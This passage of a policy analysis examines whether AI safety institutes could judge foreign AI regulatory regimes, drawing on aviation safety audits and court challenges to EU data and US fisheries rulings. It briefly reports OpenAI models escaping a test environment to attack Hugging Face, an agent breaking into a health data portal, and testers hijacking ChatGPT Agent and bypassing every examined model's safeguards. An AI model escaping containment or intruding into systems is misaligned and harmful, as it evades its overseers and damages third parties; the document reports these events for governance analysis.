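Suppose a club required an agent to handle 90% of the 79 fraud tasks safely. The agent would need 72 passes (91%), because 71 is just under 90%. A disagreement between two annotators over one ambiguous reply could therefore decide whether it met the requirement. Chance also affects the score, so an agent that scores 90% on 79 tasks might have a true success rate anywhere from the low 80s to the mid 90s.

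Researchers can accept this uncertainty. Australia's Department of Industry explained in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models. But the same uncertainty would be hard to defend in a ruling that closed a market to a whole country. A club would have to fix the settings before anyone saw a result, have at least two institutes run the test separately, and treat scores near the pass mark as undecided.

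It would also have to avoid penalising thorough testing. Testers who try harder usually find more dangerous behaviour, so a country whose institute tested its own models carefully could look worse than one whose institute barely tried. Choosing testers from outside the assessed state would help, and institutes have some experience of working in pairs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a joint test by Singapore and South Korea of how agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee.

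### What a model test can show about a regime

Even better tests would not cover everything a comparability ruling must assess, because institutes test models, while the ruling concerns laws, regulators and enforcement. Model tests can still show whether a regulator is letting dangerous models through. Suppose a country forbids developers to release any model that gives useful help with biological weapons. An institute tests ten models that the country's regulator has cleared, and three of them give such help. Even if the law is good, the regulator has evidently failed.

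The test would not show why the regulator failed. The regulator may have lacked the skill to find the problem, found it but had no power to stop the release, or kept quiet because a minister asked it to. Each failure needs a different remedy, and an assessor would have to interview officials and read their files to find out which had occurred.

A clean test result is harder to interpret, since careful developers can make a weak regulator look good. The country's developers may also be unable to build a dangerous model yet, or the testers may have missed something.

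Institutes could learn more about the regulator by repeating its tests. Suppose a regulator recorded that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, but an institute gets only 70 refusals with the same requests. Either the regulator tested badly or the developer gave it a different version of the model. Repeating the tests on a random sample of cleared models would measure how well the regulator tests, which matters for a comparability ruling and suits the institutes' skills.

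Somebody would still have to choose the pass mark. British testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A club that demanded unbreakable safeguards would therefore refuse every country, but it could require safeguards to hold out for a set time. The testers needed minutes to find a general way past one generation of models and several hours for the next. The choice between one hour and ten depends on how much risk the club will tolerate, and testers have no special authority to decide that. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, thought that each jurisdiction might rightly want to set its own risk thresholds.

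Some failures never show up in a released model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after escaping from a test environment. An institute that examined only released models might have found nothing wrong. To judge how a regime handled such an event, an assessor would need to know when the regulator learned of it and whether the regulator could have ordered the company to stop. Institute staff could add an opinion on whether the developer's containment was technically sound.

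There is a respectable case for letting institutes judge as well as test. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. It compares nine American auditing regimes and finds that public bodies were more involved in all three steps where the potential harm was severe and the information sensitive. It therefore argues that public bodies such as safety institutes should judge the evidence about advanced AI. But the paper is about governments auditing companies within their own jurisdiction, where they can compel a company to open its files. An institute judging a foreign regime would have to request files from a foreign ministry, which could refuse.

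### Britain's access to American models

The UK probably has the most capable institute in the network, but the leading models it needs to test belong to American companies. Developers let the institute test models before release under voluntary agreements, so they can withdraw access without breaking any law.

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had offered only to American organisations, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI,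 Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* said a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. That is plausible, since Australia had disclosed only a day earlier that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, as CNA reported in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official also claimed that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If so, the British tests of Astra are hard to explain unless US authorities had finished their own review first.

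By October Britain had regained at least some access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. BOL News reported in *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* that Google had so far released Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and was taking part in a voluntary American process for pre-release access. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said ministers had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers to keep the institute's access.

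He did not list the other models, and his announcement left it unclear whether the White House had withdrawn its request or whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He told reporters that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

If a club had asked the British institute to rule on the American regime during those weeks, an unfavourable ruling would have threatened American companies' sales just as Washington was deciding which models the institute could see. Even without a threat, the director would have known that such a ruling might lose the institute its access. An honest approval would still have looked like a trade for access. The earlier G7 talks about "trusted partners" would have given other governments the same worry about access.

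A single developer could apply similar pressure. Thurnherr warned that companies might withhold information from an institute that shared it too widely, at least where no law required them to provide it. A company would have an even stronger reason to withhold evidence that might shut it out of a dozen markets.

A legal right of access would reduce this problem. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act covers models that developers offer in the EU, so a company could keep its most advanced system out of reach by not selling it there. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so its rulings would be hard to distinguish from unilateral findings by the EU.

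Institutes need no permission to test open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. This helps them build expertise, but it also means that a country whose developers publish their models would face much closer examination than one whose developers keep them private, even if the second country's regulator were worse.

### The American centre

The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much closer to the leading developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't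 refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and bring in experts from other government agencies.

CAISI has found problems that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff found two unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. They combined the weaknesses with a trick that hijacks the AI itself. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Few foreign regulators could have found these weaknesses, and a judge of foreign regimes would benefit from such skill.

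Foreign governments would have trouble trusting a ruling from CAISI, though. An assessed state could not check evidence from classified tests. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administered the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre would use the network to advocate for US interests and counter authoritarian influence. Those aims are normal for a government office but unsuitable for one that judges other countries' regimes.

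CAISI has already published test results that the US government could use in commercial competition. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were easier for attackers to hijack. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as evidence of American leadership and warned against relying on foreign AI. Even if the tests were sound, a Chinese official would have had good reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would have publicised the opposite result as eagerly.

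### Who has the staff, and who is missing

Members publish too little for a proper comparison of their budgets and staff. The British institute is the best funded government-backed body of its kind, according to Business Standard. An early overview, Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, put its funding at £100 million through 2030. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one. These sums cover different periods and tasks, and some are probably out of date.

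Records of the joint tests give a better idea of capacity. The report on the third exercise, which tested two agents on fraud and leaks and included separate cybersecurity tests, lists 70 contributors from nine members. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including a university's AI institute. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of it having its own computing equipment.

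Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Judging 20 foreign regimes would add to that domestic work and require lawyers and former inspectors, whom most institutes have had little reason to hire.

China does not belong to the network, although its developers build some of the most capable models outside the United States. Institutes can test many of these models because the weights are public, but they cannot make Chinese regulators answer questions. A ruling on China's regime would therefore rest on model tests and translated law, and would come from a group that includes the United States, China's main rival. China leads a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and might encourage it to issue competing rulings.

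India is missing for a different reason. In an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, Rudra Chaudhuri explained that its government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but was still advertising for a director in May 2026. He warned that India could inherit standards it had no means of testing. India belongs to most of the forums writing AI rules, but he thought that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". If the network judged regimes, India would have even less influence there, because it would not be one of the judges. The network could invite India once its institute is working, but the present members would find China's entry much harder to accept.

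### Would judging damage the science?

Institutes can speak frankly to one another partly because what they say has few consequences. When an institute admits that its tests missed a dangerous ability, the others can improve their own tests. If the network also judged whether regimes were comparable, that admission could count against the country's regulator, and its developers could lose access to a dozen markets. Government lawyers would soon want to approve the institute's messages to the others.

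Members are already cautious about what they share, and Thurnherr's proposal shows why. She recommended that the British and American institutes freely share testing standards, incident definitions and software, but decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and results for models already on sale. She thought they should not share unreleased models, or results from testing them, with the whole network by default, because a leak could help rivals or criminals and damage developers' trust. If the network became a judge, governments would have a reason to restrict more information, including the results a judge would most need.

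In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the network to choose urgent topics that suit its members' skills and benefit from collaboration. Judging another country's courts and regulators suits those skills poorly.

The argument about trust can be overstated. Britain's institute had made no rulings when the White House asked companies to withhold models from it, so keeping to science did not protect its access. Members also lose little by sharing results that developers have agreed to publish, such as those promised in Paris in November. The risk to trust is greatest for confidential results and candid advice, which the network could keep out of any ruling.

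### Supplying evidence without deciding

Institutes could therefore contribute without judging comparability themselves. They could retest a sample of the models that a foreign regulator had cleared, publish the results, and leave another body to weigh them alongside the regime's law and enforcement record. Developers and governments might still resent an unwelcome result, but the institute would not be responsible for the decision to close a market.

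An institute that only runs tests can still end up deciding the case. If a club refused recognition whenever three models in ten were rated dangerous, the institute that gave the third such rating would in effect make the decision. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A club should do this publicly before it orders any tests, and should let the adjudicator consider other evidence when the score is close.

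An institute that only supplies evidence would face some of the same pressure over access. The club could reduce this pressure by asking several institutes to run each test and by recording any model that a developer refused to provide. It could then treat an unexplained refusal as a gap in the assessed state's case, so that withholding a model would not guarantee a better result. But a government might have a security reason for refusing, and the club would need a way to hear it in confidence.

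Other people must be able to check the evaluations. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full records of a model's inputs and outputs, its version and every setting. The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help attackers or let developers train their models on the test. An assessed state with its own institute could use the evaluators' records to rerun a disputed test. A state without one would have to ask another country's institute to rerun it, or accept a result it could not check.

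## What does aviation show, where different judges assess the same countries?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that also served as a model for the IAIO proposal, sets safety standards for civil aviation, and its staff audit how well each member state supervises its airlines. ICAO gathers much of the evidence about a country's regime but cannot close a market to that country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EU can restrict foreign airlines, and each makes its own findings using ICAO's standards. Three bodies may therefore assess the same country against the same standards, which helps show how much the choice of judge matters.

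### One standard, three assessments

ICAO's standards are annexes to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty that nearly every state has joined. ICAO's manual for auditors divides a country's safety oversight into eight "critical elements". Five concern what a state has set up: aviation law, operating regulations, an authority with clear functions, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three, licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems, concern what officials do with it. This division is similar to the one between technical compliance and effectiveness.

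ICAO's auditors score a state on these elements and ask it for a plan to correct the problems they find. If an authority creates an immediate danger by letting an airline operate below the minimum standards, the auditors record a "significant safety concern" and tell the other member states. ICAO can impose no further penalty.

The FAA has run its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme since 1992. It assesses a country when one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States or to carry an American airline's flight code. A team of inspectors and an aviation lawyer typically spends a week with the foreign authority, working through a public checklist, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The authority can then show in final discussions what it has corrected. Failure on any one of the eight elements puts the country in Category 2,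 where its airlines can keep their existing American services but cannot start new ones. An FAA team visited Kazakhstan in September 2026, for example, because Air Astana had applied to fly to the United States, and final consultations were still to come, according to Trend's *FAA completes review of Kazakhstan aviation safety oversight* (2026).

The European Commission, advised by a committee of aviation experts from the member states, can ban a single foreign airline or all of a country's airlines from the EU. It draws on ICAO audits, visits, documents from the foreign authority, and ramp inspections, in which officials check foreign aircraft parked at European airports. Airlines may read the file, comment in writing and address the committee. After the June 2026 update, the EU's Air Safety List included 154 banned airlines, 126 of them banned because of poor oversight in 16 countries,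 according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*. A foreign airline also needs an authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which gives the EU a second way to keep it out.

| | ICAO | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | A state's whole system of safety oversight | A foreign authority's oversight of airlines that serve the US market | Foreign authorities and individual airlines |
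| Who decides | ICAO's audit staff | FAA officials | The Commission for the list, EASA for authorisations |
| What follows from a bad result | A plan for corrections, and a warning to other states if the danger is immediate | No new services | A full or partial ban |

The FAA claims that its ratings have improved oversight. Its *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) says that two-thirds of the authorities the agency first assessed had deficiencies, and that 90% of rated countries had since reached Category 1. This comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, because the FAA removes countries from its list when their airlines stop serving the American market, and a government that expects to fail has little reason to seek a rating.

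### Pakistan after the licence scandal

In May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) aircraft crashed in Karachi, killing 97 people. The next month Pakistan's government announced that 262 of the country's 860 pilots might have obtained their licences by fraud. Pakistan's aviation authority had issued those licences, so the announcement cast doubt on the country's whole safety regime as well as on PIA.

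| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2020 | EASA | Suspended PIA's authorisation for six months, then kept the suspension in place |
| Early July 2020 | US Transportation Department | Revoked PIA's special permission to fly to the United States |
| 15 July 2020 | FAA | Announced that Pakistan was in Category 2 |
| September 2020 | ICAO | Advised Pakistan to stop issuing new pilot licences |
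| January 2022 | ICAO | Closed its significant safety concern |
| November 2023 | EU | Sent assessors to Pakistan |
| 29 November 2024 | EASA | Lifted PIA's suspension and authorised a second airline, Airblue |
| 16 July 2025 | United Kingdom | Ended its own ban, which dated from 2020 |
| September 2025 | FAA | Assessed Pakistan's authority for a week |
| August 2026 | United States and Pakistan | Still discussing direct flights |

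EASA acted first, within days of the announcement and without waiting for an audit. It began with a short suspension that it could extend. ICAO was the slowest to act in 2020, but it was satisfied before the others were.

EASA took almost three years longer than ICAO to restore access, partly because its review was broader. ICAO was concerned with how Pakistan licensed its pilots, while EASA wanted verifiable evidence that Pakistan's aviation authority could supervise its airlines effectively. In November 2023, the EU's assessors found that the authority had too few flight inspectors. In September 2024, European experts reviewed Pakistan's plan for corrections and then carried out unannounced remote checks. They concluded that Pakistan had solved the staffing problem and that no serious deficiencies remained, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)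 2024/3137* (2024). EASA lifted the suspension ten weeks later, saying it had "re-established sufficient confidence" in the authority, as The Financial Express' *EU safety agency lifts ban on PIA after four years* (2024) reported.

The EU gave by far the fullest public reasons. The FAA's announcement (FAA 2020) stated that Pakistan did not comply with ICAO standards but included no findings. The agency normally sends the foreign authority a detailed report, so Pakistani officials may have known more than the public. Britain's Air Safety Committee attributed the decision to an "independent and technically driven process", according to TRT World's *Pakistani airlines to fly in British skies after five years*.

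The United States will be the last to restore Pakistan's access, if it does so at all. By April 2025 the FAA had dropped Pakistan from its published ratings without explanation, probably under a 2022 rule that removes a country after two years without flights or other dealings that would keep the FAA's information current. Arab News' *Aviation watchdog wraps up Pakistan safety review* (2025) reported that the FAA's team finished its new assessment on 12 September 2025. Eleven months later, according to Uddin's *Pakistan, US discuss direct "Air" connectivity* (2026), the American consul general in Karachi was still talking to Pakistani officials about progress towards direct flights.

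This delay does not prove that the FAA is stricter than EASA, because very little American traffic was at stake. In 2020 PIA had permission for only 12 special flights to the United States and had flown seven of them, according to The Express Tribune. By contrast, the airline put its losses from the ban at about $144 million a year and counted its British routes among its most profitable. So Pakistan had more reason to satisfy the Europeans first, and the FAA had little reason to hurry.

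### When the verdicts differ

The disagreement over India was sharper, because two judges examined the same subjects only weeks apart. ICAO audited India in December 2012 and recorded two significant safety concerns, one about flight operations and one about airworthiness. In August 2013 it accepted that India had resolved both. The FAA, which had turned its attention to India because of those concerns, did its own assessment in September, returned in December and put India in Category 2 in January 2014. India regained Category 1 in 2015, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026).

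ICAO may have closed its concerns too readily, or the FAA may have found other faults. The two results are formally compatible, since ICAO had ruled on two dangers and the FAA required a pass on all eight elements. Even so, an Indian airline could not have opened a new American route. The FAA finished another assessment of India on 20 November 2026, and the result will take at least a few months.

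Armenia shows why an importer might not accept that a country has fixed its problems. The EU banned all Armenian airlines in 2020. In early 2024, ICAO's auditors found that Armenia was certifying airlines under outdated requirements. Armenia had resolved that deficiency by August, though not the others from the audit. The EU kept its ban and sent a team in September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) records that the team found real progress in Armenia's written rules, but that officials had filled in safety checklists without checking key requirements and had used an aeroplane checklist to certify a helicopter company.

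The Armenian authority told the EU's committee in November that it had closed 31 of the team's 58 observations, and proposed lifting the ban in return for a period of monitoring. The Commission refused, saying that the authority had closed the observations on its own interpretation, without evidence that the fixes worked. Armenia still got a hearing and an answer to each of its main points.

Either the FAA or the EU can be the stricter judge. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list dated 18 April, put Suriname in Category 1, but less than two months later the EU banned all Surinamese airlines. The same list put Bangladesh in Category 2, although the EU had not banned Bangladeshi airlines. Some of these differences may come from when the assessments were made or which airlines fly to each market. Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often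 the judges disagree, or why.

Evidence about political influence is just as thin. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) cites a survey in which 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to update its list on safety criteria, free of political or economic influence. That measures the list's reputation, since few passengers could know how the Commission reached a decision. The FAA's 2022 policy is more revealing. The agency now freezes a country's services at their current level as soon as it notifies the country's aviation authority of a safety concern that calls for reassessment. One stated aim is "freedom from external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities". The FAA did not name the source of the pressure, but it probably would not have mentioned pressure unless it had felt or expected some. The policy also lists inquiries from Congress as a possible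 reason for a reassessment.

Foreign governments treat air access as a diplomatic matter. According to Geo News' *Govt seeks early launch of Pakistan-US direct flights* (2026), Pakistan's interior minister raised direct flights with a US assistant secretary of state in May 2026, at a meeting that also covered counterterrorism and security for American companies at a mine. No public evidence shows that such meetings have changed a rating.

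### What the shared standard achieves

The FAA and the EU can each act alone without inventing a test because ICAO has already set standards. An AI importer without a regime of its own could likewise measure foreign ones against an agreed international standard. Such a standard would also be easier to defend to the assessed state. India and Pakistan belong to the organisation that wrote the standards the FAA applied to them, whereas the US fisheries rules measure foreign countries against an American programme. Indian and Pakistani authorities can also work on one list of faults, because every importer cares about the same eight elements.

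Central audits help importers decide which countries to assess. ICAO's findings prompted the FAA's assessment of India, and the FAA includes them in the risk analysis it uses at least once a year to decide which countries to reassess. A small state that cannot send inspectors abroad can read the same findings. But neither the FAA nor the EU lets ICAO decide for it, and both still send their own teams when a case is serious. An AI club with a central auditor should therefore expect large importers to repeat some of the auditor's work.

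Duplicate assessments are useful in an emergency. If EASA had needed to wait for ICAO in 2020, PIA could have kept flying to Europe for months after Pakistan had questioned its own pilots' licences. But duplication also meant that Pakistan had to satisfy ICAO, the EU, Britain and the United States separately. Britain restored access more than seven months after EASA, and neither decision gave any Pakistani airline permission to fly to New York.

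### Why frontier AI would be harder to judge

Aviation's judges disagree even though their standards have been developed over eight decades. The EU's team could fault Armenia for using the wrong checklist because aviation authorities broadly agree on what the right one contains. There is no such agreement on how a regulator should test a frontier model before release. If two importing states shared only a general promise to require "adequate" testing, each would have to decide what "adequate" meant, and they would probably disagree more often than the FAA and the EU do.

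Aviation officials can also measure accidents per flight. FlightGlobal reported that the Commission once turned down Nepal's request for an assessment visit as "premature" because its accident ratio was too high, and asked for at least two years of satisfactory evidence first. A European team eventually visited in September 2023, but the EU kept its ban on Nepali airlines because of continued safety concerns, according to The Kathmandu Post's *European Commission extends its decade-long ban on Nepali airlines* (2023). An AI adjudicator could not set a similar condition with any confidence, because investigators may never trace a cyberattack or a fraud to the model that helped with it, and two years without incident would be little evidence about the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

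Aircraft are also easier to inspect than AI models. A foreign airliner has to land, and an inspector at the airport can walk around it, read its technical log and check the pilots' licences. Such an inspection can catch some of the faults that the EU's team found at an Armenian airline, such as missing signatures and outdated charts. An AI developer can run a model on servers abroad and change it overnight, so the version an official tested may not be the one that customers use.

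The final difference is which countries get a bad result. Of the 84 entries on the FAA's list in April 2025, only four were in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of small Caribbean states. The United States and the EU don't depend on any of them for aircraft. An AI club, however, would have to judge the countries that supply its most important models, above all the United States.

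The nearest parallel in aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner that other authorities had accepted largely because the FAA had approved it. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. Other authorities then examined Boeing's repairs themselves before letting the aircraft fly again. They had stopped trusting the FAA's judgement of this aircraft, but the EU did not put American airlines on its list of banned airlines.

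## How can a country or company contest a ruling?

Armenia got a hearing before the EU decided to keep its airlines banned, but the Commission both heard the case and decided it. An appeal takes the dispute to a different body. A state whose regime was refused may want to appeal, and so may a careful developer based there. A citizen or a rival company may also want to contest an approval they think was wrong. Without them, nobody would contest a lenient ruling, because the assessed state and its developers have no reason to challenge a decision in their favour.

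When an importing state decides alone, most complainants have to use that state's courts. A government whose regime is rejected can also bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

| Complainant | EU courts, on data protection | US courts, on fisheries | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused state | Can probably sue over a formal decision against it | Can reapply, and can ask to join a case | Can bring a case |
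| Company that loses access | Must show that the decision affects it directly | Importers have sued | Needs a government to act for it |
| Citizen or rival who opposes an approval | Can complain to a privacy regulator, then go to court | Can sue after showing a likely injury | Needs a government to act for it |

None of these routes offers a full merits appeal, because the judges cannot declare a foreign regime comparable. The routes differ in how closely the judges examine the ruling.

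It is unclear whether a country could challenge the EU's refusal to recognise its rules. In 2021 the Court of Justice let Venezuela challenge EU sanctions, so foreign governments can sue there over measures that affect them directly. But the Commission has no duty to find a country's privacy law adequate, and a country that fails to persuade it may never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge.

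### Europe's data protection cases

Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's privacy regulator in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The regulator declined to investigate because the European Commission had already approved the American arrangements, known as Safe Harbour. Schrems challenged that decision in an Irish court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice struck down the approval in October 2015. It also told national regulators to examine such complaints even where the Commission has approved a country, although only the Court of Justice can annul the approval.

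The Commission approved a successor, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the court struck it down in July 2020 in a second case that began with Schrems. Both times the judges found that American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). In the second case, the judges themselves compared American surveillance law with EU fundamental rights, rather than checking only whether the Commission had followed its procedure. This review was close to a merits appeal, except that the court could only remove an approval.

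The 2020 judgment took effect at once. Companies could still send data under standard contracts, but a hospital using a foreign AI model might have no immediate substitute if a court annulled the model's approval. An AI statute could let judges keep a defective approval in force for a few months, unless the evidence suggested an urgent danger.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the third approval, the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, by suing the Commission directly. He did not have to wait for a national court to refer the question, but EU Law Analysis (2025) explained that he had to prove the decision directly affected him as well as that it was wrong. On 3 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected his claims on their merits. Joe Jones, in comments published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expected the Court of Justice also to consider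 the case too important to dismiss for lack of standing.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

1. The rules for appointing and dismissing judges of the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created to hear Europeans' complaints, do not secure its independence.
2. The General Court should have considered what kind of legal text created that court, because EU law requires a tribunal "previously established by law".
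3. American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.
4. The US president can secretly change the list of purposes for which they collect it.

The United States is a party to the appeal, which shows that an assessed state can help defend its own approval. On 19 November 2026, Latombe was still waiting for a ruling (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). By then, more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework, and the EU's highest court had not settled its legality in over three years.

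The American regime changed while the case was pending. The US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the promises companies make under the framework. The EDPB, the board of national privacy regulators, noted that the framework explicitly refers to the FTC's independence, and in July it asked the European Commission for a review. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling had major implications for transfers. Duball reported that American and European officials at the IAPP Europe Congress 2026, a privacy conference, said they saw no threat to the framework.

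Latombe's case may not settle that argument. According to the National Law Review, the General Court appears to have judged American law as it stood in July 2023. Schrems was drafting a separate challenge based on the FTC ruling. A court hearing a challenge to an AI approval could likewise rule on a regime that had since changed. An AI statute should therefore let people demand a new review when the facts change and go to court if the adjudicator refuses.

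### The fisheries findings in court

American judges focus on the agency's reasoning, not on whether they would have reached the same finding. They set aside a finding if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that their own evidence contradicts.

The longest dispute concerns fishing off New Zealand's North Island, where nets threaten the Māui dolphin, one of the world's smallest and rarest.

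| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | NOAA Fisheries rejected a conservation group's petition for an import ban |
| November 2020 | The agency found two fisheries comparable |
| November 2022 | The US Court of International Trade banned several kinds of fish from them |
| January 2024 | The agency approved the fisheries again, and the court later lifted its ban |
| 26 August 2025 | The court annulled the new approval |
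| Three days later | The agency approved all New Zealand's fisheries in its worldwide findings |
| March 2026 | The agency issued another approval |
| 13 July 2026 | The court let a challenge to that approval continue but refused to ban imports in the meantime |

The annulled approval rested on a seven-page memorandum. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves of the US Court of International Trade found in *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2025) that officials had skipped several parts of the American standard. New Zealand had answered "no" in its application when asked whether it had an overarching rule aimed at reducing accidental deaths to nearly zero. Officials did not address that answer in the memorandum, or the evidence that the fisheries caught orcas, whales and seals. The US government's lawyers offered better explanations in court, but the judge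 would not let them justify the decision after the fact.

Procedural review can make officials explain a decision without changing it. By 2026 the agency had written a memorandum of at least 64 pages. It estimated that the fisheries killed 0.056 Māui dolphins a year, or about one every 18 years, and explained why it considered New Zealand's different system as effective as the American one. At a preliminary stage, the same judge found these explanations plausible enough to refuse an immediate ban. New Zealand had not changed its rules on Māui dolphins since 2020, which means much of the improvement was in how the agency explained them.

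Annulling the approval did not close the market either. The judge held that a ban becomes compulsory when the agency refuses or ends a finding. The agency had granted one, so she sent the case back. She dismissed it as moot after the worldwide findings superseded the annulled approval. According to the US Court of International Trade (2026), the conservation group later argued that New Zealand had put off protecting the dolphins because it expected each new finding to end the latest lawsuit. An AI adjudicator could escape review in the same way by reissuing approvals as models change.

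Importers have had more success against refusals. In October 2025 seafood companies and trade groups sued over swimming crab from Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. Within three weeks the government agreed to reconsider and to suspend the coming ban, according to the US Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026). In May 2026 the government approved three of the countries and refused the Philippines again. The suspension kept Philippine crab in the American market for a little over five extra months.

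Conservation groups objected that this settlement broke an earlier one with them, and that the agency's rules keep a ban in effect while it reconsiders. The court never ruled on these objections, because the new findings made the dispute moot. In Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), three groups have since challenged approvals for fisheries in eight places, including India, Norway, Taiwan and the UK.

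### Who could sue over an AI ruling?

Schrems could complain because Facebook moved his own data, but a citizen who fears a dangerous foreign model has no comparable stake until it harms her. In the New Zealand case, the group had to show that an American import ban would probably help the dolphins. The government replied that the United States took only about 8% of New Zealand's exports of wild finned fish, and that New Zealand had changed none of its measures for the disputed fisheries during the earlier 17-month ban. The judge still accepted that lower demand could affect fishing, and she counted New Zealand's decision to join the case as a sign that it cared about a ban.

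An AI complainant might find this harder, since criminals could keep using a refused model from abroad. The Court of International Trade might not hear the case, because the jurisdiction it used in the fisheries cases covers import bans made for reasons other than public health or safety. A ban on unsafe AI would probably go to an ordinary federal court instead. An AI statute should specify who may sue, including developers from the assessed state, businesses that use their models and established safety groups.

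### The shrimp case at the WTO

A government that distrusts the importing country's courts can contest a refusal at the WTO. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand did this when the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. To be certified, a country with turtles in its fishing grounds generally had to require turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let turtles escape from nets.

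In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the WTO's dispute panels, accepted the purpose and general design of the US ban because requiring the devices was closely connected to saving turtles and American trawlers had to use them too. But it ruled that a good environmental purpose could not by itself justify treating countries differently, and that the United States also had to apply the ban fairly.

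The Appellate Body found that it had not. American officials demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and took too little account of conditions in other countries. They gave applicants no formal hearing, gave no written reasons for refusals, and offered no review. The United States had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas and given some of them three years to adapt, while Asian exporters had about four months.

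The United States kept the ban but rewrote the guidelines. Officials would now accept a foreign programme that was "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, and give applicants more chance to respond before refusing them. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in October 2001 (Pruzin, 2001). The later import rule for other fisheries also uses the phrase "comparable in effectiveness".

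An AI club that required other countries to copy its statute would have a weak case at the WTO. It would have a much stronger one if it accepted different laws that gave equal safety and explained each refusal. WTO judges would decide whether the importing state's treatment of the foreign regulator broke trade rules, but would not rate the regulator themselves. If the importing state lost, it would normally have to change the measure but not compensate developers for sales they had already lost.

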